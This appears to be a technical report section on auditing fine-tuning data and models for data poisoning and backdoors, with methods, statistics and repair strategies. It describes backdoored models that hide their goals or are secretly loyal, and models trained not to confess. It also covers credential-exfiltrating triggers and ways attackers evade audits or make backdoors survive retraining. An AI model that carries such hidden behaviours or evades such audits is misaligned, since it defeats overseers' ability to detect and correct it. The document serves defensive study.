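An auditor can test a suspected supplier by training one model with its data and one without, then comparing the two. Suppose the 60,000 public examples in the invented mixture come from six datasets, so that there are seven suppliers including the contractor. To test them all, the auditor needs one training set with all the data and seven that each leave out one supplier's data.

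One run per version is not enough, because chance alone can decide whether a backdoor takes hold. If a measured behaviour varies between runs with a standard deviation of s, the number of runs per version needed for an 80% chance of detecting a difference d, at the usual 5% significance level, is roughly

$$n \approx \frac{16\,s^2}{d^2}$$

If s is 15 percentage points, detecting a 20-point difference takes about nine runs per version, and detecting a 5-point difference takes 144. Paulo and colleagues used 12 runs for each comparison, combining four random starting points with three orders of the data. At 12 runs per version, the totals for the mixture are as follows:

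| What the auditor wants to find | Versions, including the full dataset | Training runs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Which of seven suppliers is responsible | 8 | 96 |
| Which of 100 annotators, leaving out one at a time | 101 | 1,212 |
| Which of 100 annotators, leaving out about half at a time | 8 | 96 |

The method in the last row gives each annotator a different seven-digit code of zeros and ones. The first of the seven reduced versions leaves out everyone whose first digit is one, the second everyone whose second digit is one, and so on. If one annotator is responsible, the versions without the behaviour show which digits of that person's code are one. With two dishonest annotators, the results would mix their codes. Two annotators who each wrote 50 poisoned examples could also escape detection in the one-at-a-time test, because leaving out either one would still leave enough poisoned examples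 for a nearly complete backdoor.

Smaller trial runs save compute, but the auditor should not shrink every supplier's share equally. A random tenth of the mixture would contain about five of 50 poisoned examples, and the curve that Souly and colleagues fitted predicts an attack success rate of only 1% at that number. A trial run with all 400 examples from a suspected annotator and 4,600 from other people would include all 50 and use a twentieth of the compute of a full run. The other examples should resemble the developer's real mixture, since some poison works only alongside similar clean data.

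These comparisons work only if the auditor can observe the behaviour, and ordinary tests will show no difference when the trigger is unknown. Suppose the trigger occurs in one of every 10,000 ordinary prompts and works 85% of the time. A test of 1,000 prompts then has about a 90% chance of containing no trigger, and the expected difference between the models is less than 0.01 percentage points. Extra training runs do not help, because the auditor tests every model on the same uninformative prompts.

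The supplier's own prompts are more likely to contain the trigger. The auditor could divide the contractor's 40,000 examples at random, train one model on the public data plus the first half, and train another on the public data alone. For each example in the second half, with prompt x and label y, the auditor would then compute

$$d(x,y) = \log p_{\text{with}}(y \mid x) - \log p_{\text{without}}(y \mid x)$$

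If the contractor's data contains 50 poisoned examples, about 25 will be in each half. The Llama curve predicts an attack success rate of about 66% for 25 poisoned examples among 80,000, so the first model should assign much higher probability to the attacker's labels in the second half than the other model does. Clean labels will also become somewhat more probable as the model learns the contractor's style, so the auditor would read the examples with unusually large differences, then repeat the test with the halves swapped. None of the studies above tested this design, and it would miss an attack whose poisoned examples have little in common.

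### Predicting what the data will teach

Interpretability tools, which translate a model's activations into recognisable concepts, may let an auditor form suspicions about a dataset before training on it. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) applied one such tool, a sparse autoencoder, to preference data, which consists of pairs of chosen and rejected answers. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that breaks activations down into thousands of features, many of which correspond to a topic or style.

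The researchers grouped features that tend to occur together and grouped answer pairs on similar topics. For each group of pairs, they measured which features were more common in the chosen answers than in the rejected ones, compared with the rest of the dataset. They discarded results that reversed between two halves of the data, then ranked the others as predictions of what training would teach the model.

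They tested the predictions on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and Dolci, a public preference dataset. The predicted changes in features matched the changes after training with an R² of 0.9, where 1 is a perfect match. The tool also found chosen answers that complied with unsafe requests, and the model became less safe after training. A second version looked for effects limited to certain kinds of prompt, such as flattering replies to speculative physics. Its R² was 0.58, partly because many of these groups of prompts each made up only about 0.1% of the data, which might be too little to change the model noticeably.

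That limit matters for poisoning because 0.1% of the invented mixture is 100 examples, and some backdoors need only 50. A rare string used as a trigger may also have no feature of its own.

SFT data has no rejected answers to compare with, so Bhalla and colleagues built a version for unpaired data. They used it to find a large group of questionable fan fiction, but did not report how well it predicts the effects of training.

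Another option is to use the model's own answer in place of the rejected one. Kowal and colleagues tested a method of this kind, called projection difference, which scores each example by

$$v \cdot \left[a(x,y) - a(x,y')\right]$$

Here a is the model's activations, y is the label, y′ is the answer the model would have given anyway, and v is the direction for a chosen concept. A high score means the label expresses the concept more than the model's own answer does. At the measured speed, scoring 100,000 examples would take about four hours, compared with 32 hours for influence functions. Unlike the autoencoder, this method checks only for concepts the auditor thought to include.

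## Examining the fine-tuned model and repairing it

After training, a developer can check the model itself for signs of poisoning. The auditor usually doesn't know what triggers the bad behaviour, and the methods need different kinds of access.

| Kind of audit | What the auditor does | Access needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Questioning | Asks about hidden aims, or writes the start of an answer and lets the model continue | Chat; for some techniques, control over the raw text the model receives |
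| Automated scenario testing | Has a second model hold many varied conversations with the first | Chat |
| Searching for triggers | Tries candidate strings and checks for a sudden change in behaviour | The model's files |
| Comparing before and after | Runs the same text through the model from before fine-tuning and the one from after | Both models, with token probabilities to compare outputs or weights to compare internals |

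A developer auditing its own model has all of this access, but a customer who uses the model through an online service can often do little more than send prompts and read the responses.

### Questioning a model with a secret loyalty

*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* tests audits that use only a model's inputs and outputs. The researchers fine-tuned models of 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters to encourage violence and other extreme acts on behalf of one politician, but only when the user already held extreme views and wanted to act in that politician's favour. Many of the 60,237 training conversations showed the model refusing because the user did not hold extreme views or supported someone else.

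The training worked at every size. The models showed the behaviour in about 70% of new conversations that met the conditions, compared with at most 2.5% of conversations where the user was not extreme and at most 1% of conversations about another politician.

The researchers then tried five ways of questioning the models. They asked directly, wrote the start of an answer, wrote the start of a private-looking scratchpad, dropped the chat format, and had the model write the user's side of the conversation. They tried each technique 30 times per model at each level of knowledge.

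| What the auditor knew | Detection rate per technique |
| --- | --- |
| Models can have hidden objectives | 0% |
| Models can be secretly loyal to someone | 0% |
| The condition that activates this loyalty, but not whom the model serves | 0% |
| Whom the model serves, but not the condition | 0% to 17% |

Zero successes in 150 attempts, with all five techniques combined, means the true rate is probably below about 2%. Automated scenario testing with Petri did no better at the first three levels. When the auditor knew both the politician and the condition, Petri brought out the behaviour in 40% to 50% of conversations. But the original 1.5-billion-parameter model, which had no secret loyalty, also gave loyal-looking answers in 70% of conversations. An auditor therefore needs to run the same test on the original model and with other politicians' names.

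Testing every possibility soon requires too many conversations to be practical. For example, testing 50 public figures under 20 conditions, with 20 conversations for each combination, would take 20,000 conversations.

Even then, the conversations might not resemble the training data closely enough to trigger the behaviour. The researchers trained three more models on data with poison rates of 12.5%, 6.25% and 3.125%. These models showed the behaviour in 55.5% to 64.5% of the researchers' own test conversations, but in only three of 300 Petri conversations. A loyalty this narrow is harder to find, though it would also be less useful to an attacker.

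Reading the training data worked better. Claude Haiku 4.5 rated 100 random conversations from each dataset for how concerning they were.

| Poison rate | Poisoned conversations expected in the sample | Conversations given the top rating | Poisoned ones among those |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 12.5% | 12 or 13 | 7 | 5 |
| 6.25% | 6 | 5 | 3 |
| 3.125% | 3 | 3 | 1 |

The last row is based on a single poisoned conversation, and the researchers tested no rate below 1%, though a smuggled attack would usually be below that. From the figures, the monitor seems to have caught about 40% of the poison and given its top rating to about 2% of the clean conversations. At those rates, it would raise about 20 correct flags and 2,000 false ones in the invented mixture of 100,000 examples, 50 of them poisoned. The poison was also openly harmful, which should have made it easier to recognise.

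All three models saw poisoned examples about 48,000 times, because the researchers lowered the poison rate by adding clean data. The results therefore don't show how few examples a secret loyalty needs. The researchers also used the same settings to train a simple backdoor, in which a fixed phrase produced a fixed answer. The model learned this backdoor after it saw between 640 and 832 training examples, and the backdoor worked every time by 896. The secret loyalty needed the whole set of about 60,000 examples to reach 70%, which the researchers attribute to its complexity.

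After about 1,000 examples, the model with the simple backdoor also gave the attacker's answer to 21% of prompts without the trigger. This rate didn't fall to 1% until 16,000 examples. An auditor might notice a backdoor early in training just by using the model.

### Automated auditors on 56 models

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) measured how well an automated auditor finds hidden behaviours. They trained 56 versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, each with one of 14 behaviours, such as inventing citations or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Each model learned its behaviour from either example conversations or documents describing it, and was then trained not to confess it, using one of two methods.

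The auditor was an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5, which investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could make ten guesses at the end of a run, and one correct guess counted as success. With chat alone, it succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, which had another model write many varied openings for the audited model to continue as plain text, raised this to 58.0%. Some tools made the agent less successful. Altering the audited model's activations to make it more honest lowered the success rate to 22.3%, because the audited models then reported faults they did not have and the agent pursued these false leads.

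The averages are too optimistic for someone auditing SFT data. Models trained on documents were the easiest to audit, but contractors deliver example conversations. On models trained on conversations and given the stronger training against confessing, the average success rate was 22.2%, and no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Half of the conversations that taught the behaviour were demonstrations of it, far more than one annotator could supply. The main results also include no clean models, so they don't show how often the agent would wrongly flag one.

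One of the 14 behaviours resembled a backdoor, because the model gave users who worked at Anthropic only positive feedback. The agent rarely discovered this by chatting with the model. When it had the model write the user's side of the conversation, the model made up users who worked at Anthropic. This way, the agent found the behaviour in 14 of 16 runs on a version trained on conversations, even though that training had excluded the user's messages from the loss.

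### Searching for a trigger

A scanner from Microsoft also gets the model to reproduce its training prompts. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, found that backdoored models tend to memorise poisoned examples more strongly than clean ones. The scanner gives the model only the markers that normally come before a user's message, samples 510 continuations with different settings, and collects strings that recur. It then places each candidate string x before a few ordinary prompts p and computes

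$$L(x) = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p \in P}\left[\gamma L_{\text{attn}}(x,p) + \delta L_{\text{ent}}(x,p) + \zeta L_{\text{div}}(x,p)\right]$$

P is the set of prompts, and γ, δ and ζ are weights. The first term measures how much attention flows from the prompt to the candidate, which is usually low for a trigger because the model processes the trigger almost separately from the prompt. The second measures the randomness of the output, and the third measures how probable the model's normal answer remains. A real trigger should make all three low. The scanner takes the ten lowest-scoring candidates and checks whether any of them sharply changes the model's answers.

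Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 41 models with a backdoor that produced a fixed phrase. It found 36 (88%) and flagged none of 13 clean models, although with so few clean models the true false-positive rate could be as high as about 20%. In the five it missed, the trigger was not among the recurring strings or did not reach the top ten. The scanner also found five of six models that wrote insecure code when triggered. For that test, the researchers measured the change with a tool that checks code for vulnerabilities, so an auditor still has to decide what kinds of change to measure.

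Microsoft says the scanner works best on backdoors that produce a fixed response and may miss other kinds, and recommends using it alongside other defences. The scanner may also work less well when the developer leaves prompts out of the loss, as Amazon did, because training then does less to make the model memorise the trigger.

Poison without a fixed trigger is harder for the scanner to detect. In *Localize-and-Detect*, Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea (2026) ran the scanner on 18 models whose poison took effect on a whole type of task. It flagged none of them, even though fragments of the attacker's text appeared in the output of all 18. It also missed two of four models that did have a trigger string.

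*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a similar problem with a backdoor that responds to obsessive enthusiasm for a fictional series. Only one of 512 short, unprompted outputs was related to it. In an Alignment Forum post, Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to use a known bad behaviour to find its trigger when that trigger was defined by its meaning, such as a date in the future. Their methods worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

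### Comparing the model's answers before and after

Sun and colleagues designed an audit method for poison that takes effect on a whole type of request, such as requests for a short poem. The auditor needs the base model, the fine-tuned model and a list of tasks the attacker might have chosen. Their list had 141 tasks, with up to 30 prompts for each.

First, the base model writes a continuation for every prompt. Both models then read the same text, and the auditor compares their probabilities for the next token at each position, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

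$$D_{\text{JS}}(p, q) = \tfrac{1}{2} D_{\text{KL}}(p \,\|\, m) + \tfrac{1}{2} D_{\text{KL}}(q \,\|\, m), \qquad m = \tfrac{1}{2}(p + q)$$

Here p and q are the two models' probabilities, and the result is zero when p and q are identical. The auditor averages the result over each task and keeps the three tasks with the highest averages. This step needs only the probabilities of the five most likely tokens, which many online services supply.

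Clean training data changes a model's probabilities too, so the auditor then samples 90 responses per task from each model. The method searches for words and phrases that recur in the fine-tuned model's responses but never appear in the base model's. It reports poisoning if one appears in at least 60% of the fine-tuned model's responses.

The main test used 108 versions of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, each trained on 1,000 clean examples and 10, 30 or 50 poisoned ones. The method identified the right task in 56 of them, and in 61 of 108 versions of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. It also flagged one of 30 clean models, and one or two of another 48, depending on the random seed. The recurring false alarms came from ordinary phrases the models had learned, such as "make sure" in summaries of dialogues.

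The success of the audit depended heavily on the strength of the attack.

| Llama models | Number | Right task reported |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attack success rate of at least 60% | 53 | 45 |
| Attack success rate below 60% | 55 | 11 |

This is partly because the researchers used the same 60% threshold to define a successful attack and to set the alarm. A model that promoted a fraudulent product in 40% of its answers would do a lot of harm but might still pass. Lowering the threshold would catch more of these models but also wrongly flag more clean ones.

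The method also depends on the task list including the poisoned task. When the researchers removed that task from the list, 100 of the 108 models passed as clean. The method also did worse with more varied training data, and a developer's real mixture may cover hundreds of tasks. With clean examples from 20 tasks, it found the poisoned task in eight of 12 models, but with examples from 40 or 100 tasks it found at most two, because ordinary learning had changed other tasks more. Checking ten tasks instead of three brought the number back to eight, but in the main test, a shortlist of ten wrongly flagged three of eight clean models.

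An attacker can evade the search for repeated phrases by varying the wording. In one test, an attack that rotated among five names for its target still worked but went undetected. The search would also miss a backdoor activated by a trigger string, because none of the test prompts would contain that string.

The first step worked on Yan and colleagues' topic-triggered attack. It ranked the targeted type of request first among 14 groups for six of seven poisoned models and for none of eight clean comparison models. But slanted opinions don't have to repeat any phrase, so the second step might not confirm the finding.

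### Comparing activations and learning speed

A comparison of internals can show what the training data was about even when the auditor knows nothing about it. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran 10,000 unrelated web texts through a model from before and after fine-tuning. They averaged the difference in activations at each of the first five tokens:

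$$\bar{\delta}_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[h_j^{\text{fine-tuned}}(x_i) - h_j^{\text{base}}(x_i)\right]$$

Here h_j denotes the activations at token j in the model's middle layer, and N is the number of texts. The researchers translated this average difference into words. They also added it to the fine-tuned model's activations while the model answered ordinary questions, which made the answers resemble the training data. For example, a model trained on false facts about baking brought recipes into answers on other subjects.

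A GPT-5 agent received both kinds of result and could also send five prompts to the two models. It identified the broad aim of the training for 91% of 33 models, compared with 39% for an agent that had no activation results but could send 50 prompts. One of the 33 models had acquired a preference for cats from training on lists of numbers, and the agent with activation results identified that too.

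The traces fade quickly when the fine-tuning data is mixed with unrelated text, which is a problem for anyone auditing merged data. In tests by Minder and colleagues, adding a tenth as much unrelated text weakened the traces considerably. When they mixed 40,000 examples with an equal amount of unrelated text, the agents could no longer reliably name even the topic. The 50 poisoned examples in the invented mixture would be outnumbered about 2,000 to one, so this method would probably reveal nothing about them. It may be more useful on a trial model trained only on one annotator's work, though Minder and colleagues did not test it for that purpose.

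Access to a model's internals does not always help. Sun and colleagues found the poisoned task among the top three in 25 of 108 models using a simpler comparison of activations, and in 73 using token probabilities.

Another approach compares how quickly models learn. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on blatant examples of a suspected behaviour while updating only a small random share of the weights. A model that already had the behaviour hidden behind some condition learned to show it openly sooner than a control model. They built five pairs of 8-billion-parameter models that ten questioning techniques could not tell apart. For most of the behaviours, updating 3% to 10% of the weights separated the pairs best. When they updated too many weights, the control model caught up.

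This test requires only a rough guess at the behaviour and no guess at the trigger. It distinguished seven smaller AuditBench models from their base model using examples that were related to the hidden behaviour but didn't match it exactly. However, those seven models already showed their behaviour fairly clearly, and Kane and colleagues have not tried the method in a realistic audit.

### How much a clean audit should reassure

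Like a clean sample of the data, a clean model audit lowers suspicion only as far as its recall allows. Let π be the chance of poison that the auditor estimated beforehand, r the audit's recall on poisoned models, and f its false-positive rate. After a clean result, the chance is

$$P(\text{poisoned} \mid \text{clean result}) = \frac{\pi(1-r)}{\pi(1-r) + (1-\pi)(1-f)}$$

If an auditor initially puts the chance that a model is poisoned at 10%, a clean result from Localize-and-Detect lowers it to about 5%. The method flagged 57 of the 108 poisoned Llama models, one of them for the wrong task, which gives a recall of about 53%. Its false-positive rate was about 3%, so the chance of poison after a clean result is 0.047 / (0.047 + 0.873). For attacks with a success rate below 60%, recall was only about 20%, and a clean result lowers the chance only to 8%. If the auditor instead uses questioning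 that detects nothing until they know whom the model serves, a clean result without that knowledge leaves the chance at 10%.

These recall figures apply to attacks that the researchers chose. A developer can get more relevant recall figures by planting harmless backdoors in trial models, using its own data and training settings, and counting how many the audit finds. Running both Microsoft's scanner and Localize-and-Detect would also help, since the first looks for trigger strings and the second for poisoned tasks.

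### Quarantining the supplier and retraining

If an audit finds a backdoor, the developer has to deal with both the data and the model. The safest first step is to quarantine everything from the supplier responsible, even though most of it is probably honest work. If reliable records show which annotator wrote the poisoned examples, the developer can quarantine only that annotator's work. The quarantine should also cover copies of the data in other mixtures and any training data the poisoned model has written, since a model trained on another model's outputs can pick up its traits.

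Isolating the poisoned examples and the poisoned model is better than deleting them. The examples show what triggers the backdoor, and the model provides a baseline for testing a repair.

Quarantining the data doesn't repair a model that has already learned from it. The most dependable repair is to retrain without the suspect examples, starting from a clean checkpoint, which is a copy of the model saved before it saw any of them. Developers usually shuffle their data, so the clean checkpoint is normally the one saved before fine-tuning began. The developer also has to repeat every later stage of training, which can cost far more than the fine-tuning.

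Retraining fails if enough poison remains in the data, and the curve Souly and colleagues fitted suggests 20 examples could be enough. It also fails if the starting checkpoint already contained the backdoor, as in the downloaded base models Boisvert and colleagues tested. The developer should therefore run the triggered prompts on that checkpoint before retraining.

### Continuing to train on clean data

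Further training on clean data is cheaper, but it seldom removes a backdoor completely. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues planted backdoors in models and then applied standard safety training. Bullwinkel and colleagues recount that the backdoors survived supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, which trains a model on prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour. Adversarial training made the backdoors harder to detect.

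Newer results are more encouraging about fine-tuning. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents a backdoor that sent a file of credentials to an attacker. They then fine-tuned the agents on 5,000 clean sessions, followed by reinforcement learning on programming tasks.

| Model size | Attack success before | After clean fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
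| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 billion parameters | 100% | 8% | 7% |
| 7 billion parameters | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| 30 billion parameters | 100% | 7% | 8% |

The remaining success rates are dangerous if an attacker can try repeatedly. At a 20% success rate, at least one of ten independent attempts would succeed about 89% of the time. Further fine-tuning on the same clean data reduced the rate for the 7-billion-parameter model but did not eliminate the backdoor. Reinforcement learning made little difference in this test, and it raised the largest model's rate from 6% to 12% when the trigger came early in a session. The training rewarded solving programming tasks, so it probably put no pressure on the model to unlearn its response to the trigger.

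A simple approximation helps explain why clean data sometimes works. If L_b is the loss on the attacker's examples, L_c the loss on clean ones, θ the weights and η the learning rate, one clean update changes the backdoor's loss to roughly

$$L_b(\theta - \eta\nabla L_c) \approx L_b(\theta) - \eta\,\nabla L_b \cdot \nabla L_c$$

If the two gradients point in opposite directions, the update makes the attacker's labels less probable. If they are nearly perpendicular, the update barely affects the backdoor. This is a reason to choose clean data that resembles the poisoned examples.

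*Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) reports that typical backdoors lost 50% to 70% of their effectiveness over several rounds of later fine-tuning. But an attacker who controls the model before release can prepare a backdoor to survive further training. In Zhan and colleagues' experiments, such a backdoor in a 7-billion-parameter model still succeeded 74% of the time after fine-tuning and 76% after reinforcement learning.

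Zhan and colleagues planted their backdoor with 2,345 pairs of sessions, one with the trigger and one without in each pair, and found that stronger backdoors survived better. A data supplier has much less control, and a backdoor planted with 50 examples slipped into a dataset might fade more easily. But a developer would need to know the trigger to confirm that the backdoor had faded.

### Unlearning the trigger

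A developer who knows the trigger can train the model to ignore it, using prompts that contain the trigger paired with normal answers. About 100 such examples greatly weakened the language-switching backdoor that Souly and colleagues planted, so this method can be quick and inexpensive enough to serve as a stopgap while the developer prepares to retrain.

The model may unlearn one trigger string and still respond to others. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that parts of a trigger often worked as well as the whole. In one very small model, a single token from the trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words other than the planted trigger could also produce harmful answers. The corrective examples should therefore include fragments and synonyms of the trigger and vary its position in the prompt.

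A developer who has seen the bad behaviour but doesn't know the trigger might be able to get the trigger from the model. *From Poisoned to Aware* proposes using reinforcement learning to teach a poisoned model to output its own trigger, which the developer could then train against.

Developers can also try to disable the backdoor inside the model. *LLM Forensics* (2026) describes a harmless backdoor in which fixed strings made models of 1 and 8 billion parameters continue English text in French or German. The internal features that best detected the trigger did not necessarily control the language switch, but turning off certain other features suppressed it. Auditors may therefore need to look beyond the features that detect a trigger to find the ones to turn off.

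After any repair, the developer should test the model on triggered prompts and variants that were not used in the repair. If 300 of these produce no malicious answers, the true attack success rate could still be as high as 1%. At that rate, an attacker who made 100 independent attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.
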